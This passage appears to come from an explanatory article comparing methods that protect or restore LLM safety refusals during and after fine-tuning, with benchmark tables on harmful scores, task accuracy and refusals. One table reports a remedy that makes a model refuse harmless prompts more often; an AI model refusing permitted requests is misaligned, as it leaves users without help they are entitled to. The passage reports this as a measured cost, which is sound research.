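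There is little independent evidence for NLSR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes NLSR without retesting it. Seth and colleagues include it in their library, but their main comparisons cover other methods. They also note that its premise is disputed, because Kaustubh Ponkshe and colleagues reported in 2025 that weight changes for safety and for general ability are not linearly separable.

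### What protection and repair cost

Yi and colleagues compared NLSR with several other methods on the same AGNEWS data:

| Method | When it acts | Harmful score | AGNEWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% | 88.8% |
| VLGuard | During training | 50.7% | 88.4% |
| ConstrainedSFT | During training | 42.8% | 88.6% |
| Lisa | During training | 40.7% | 60.2% |
| SafeLoRA | After training | 48.5% | 75.7% |
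| NLSR | After training | 19.7% | 87.8% |

Neither protecting refusals during fine-tuning nor repairing them afterward always preserves more accuracy. Lisa, which adds safety data to the training, lowered accuracy by 28.6 points, while ConstrainedSFT, which limits changes to the first tokens of an answer, barely lowered it. SafeLoRA, which repairs whole layers, lowered it by 13.1 points in the same comparison. SafeLoRA also cut GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 27.2%, but in tests by Seth and colleagues, the repaired model scored about 9 points higher on GSM8K than the unrepaired one. The loss evidently depends on the settings as well as the method.

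Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model on legal data and found that protecting refusals during training worked better than restoring them afterwards. The original model refused 80.3% of harmful requests on average, and fine-tuning reduced this to 51.9%. Task Arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from separate safety training to the finished model, raised the rate to 72.8% within seconds. SafeGrad, a projection method that protects a set of refusals, raised it to 93.6% but required repeating the fine-tuning. SafeGrad also left accuracy on legal questions 10.1 points higher than unprotected fine-tuning did. On maths, where fine-tuning had done little damage, Task Arithmetic did slightly better than SafeGrad, at 96.7% against 93.7%.

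Some of these models refuse more often than the original, and the average would be 100% for a model that refused everything. Task accuracy doesn't reveal that cost. Nikkumbh and colleagues did measure it, comparing SafeGrad with a simpler remedy that mixes five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals into the training data. Averaged over two seeds, the results were:

| Model | Korean answers flagged | Harmless English prompts refused | General score (1–7) |
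|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.2% | 9.6% | 6.32 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.87 |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 5.87 |
| Refusals mixed in | 6.2% | 15.0% | 5.88 |

Neither remedy lowered the general score any further. Mixing in refusals brought flagged answers almost back to the original level, but the model then refused 1.5 times as many harmless prompts as the untuned model. SafeGrad reduced flagged answers less, but added almost no unnecessary refusals. Nobody read the answers from either protected model, and if the guard responds to the wording of refusals, it may score the model trained on more refusals too favourably.

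Methods that restore refusals after training need a carefully chosen strength. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on conversations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusals on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. Applying one such method, Task Arithmetic, at a fifth of full strength raised refusals to 72.0%, while accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 50.6% to 50.0%. At full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and accuracy to 20.7%.
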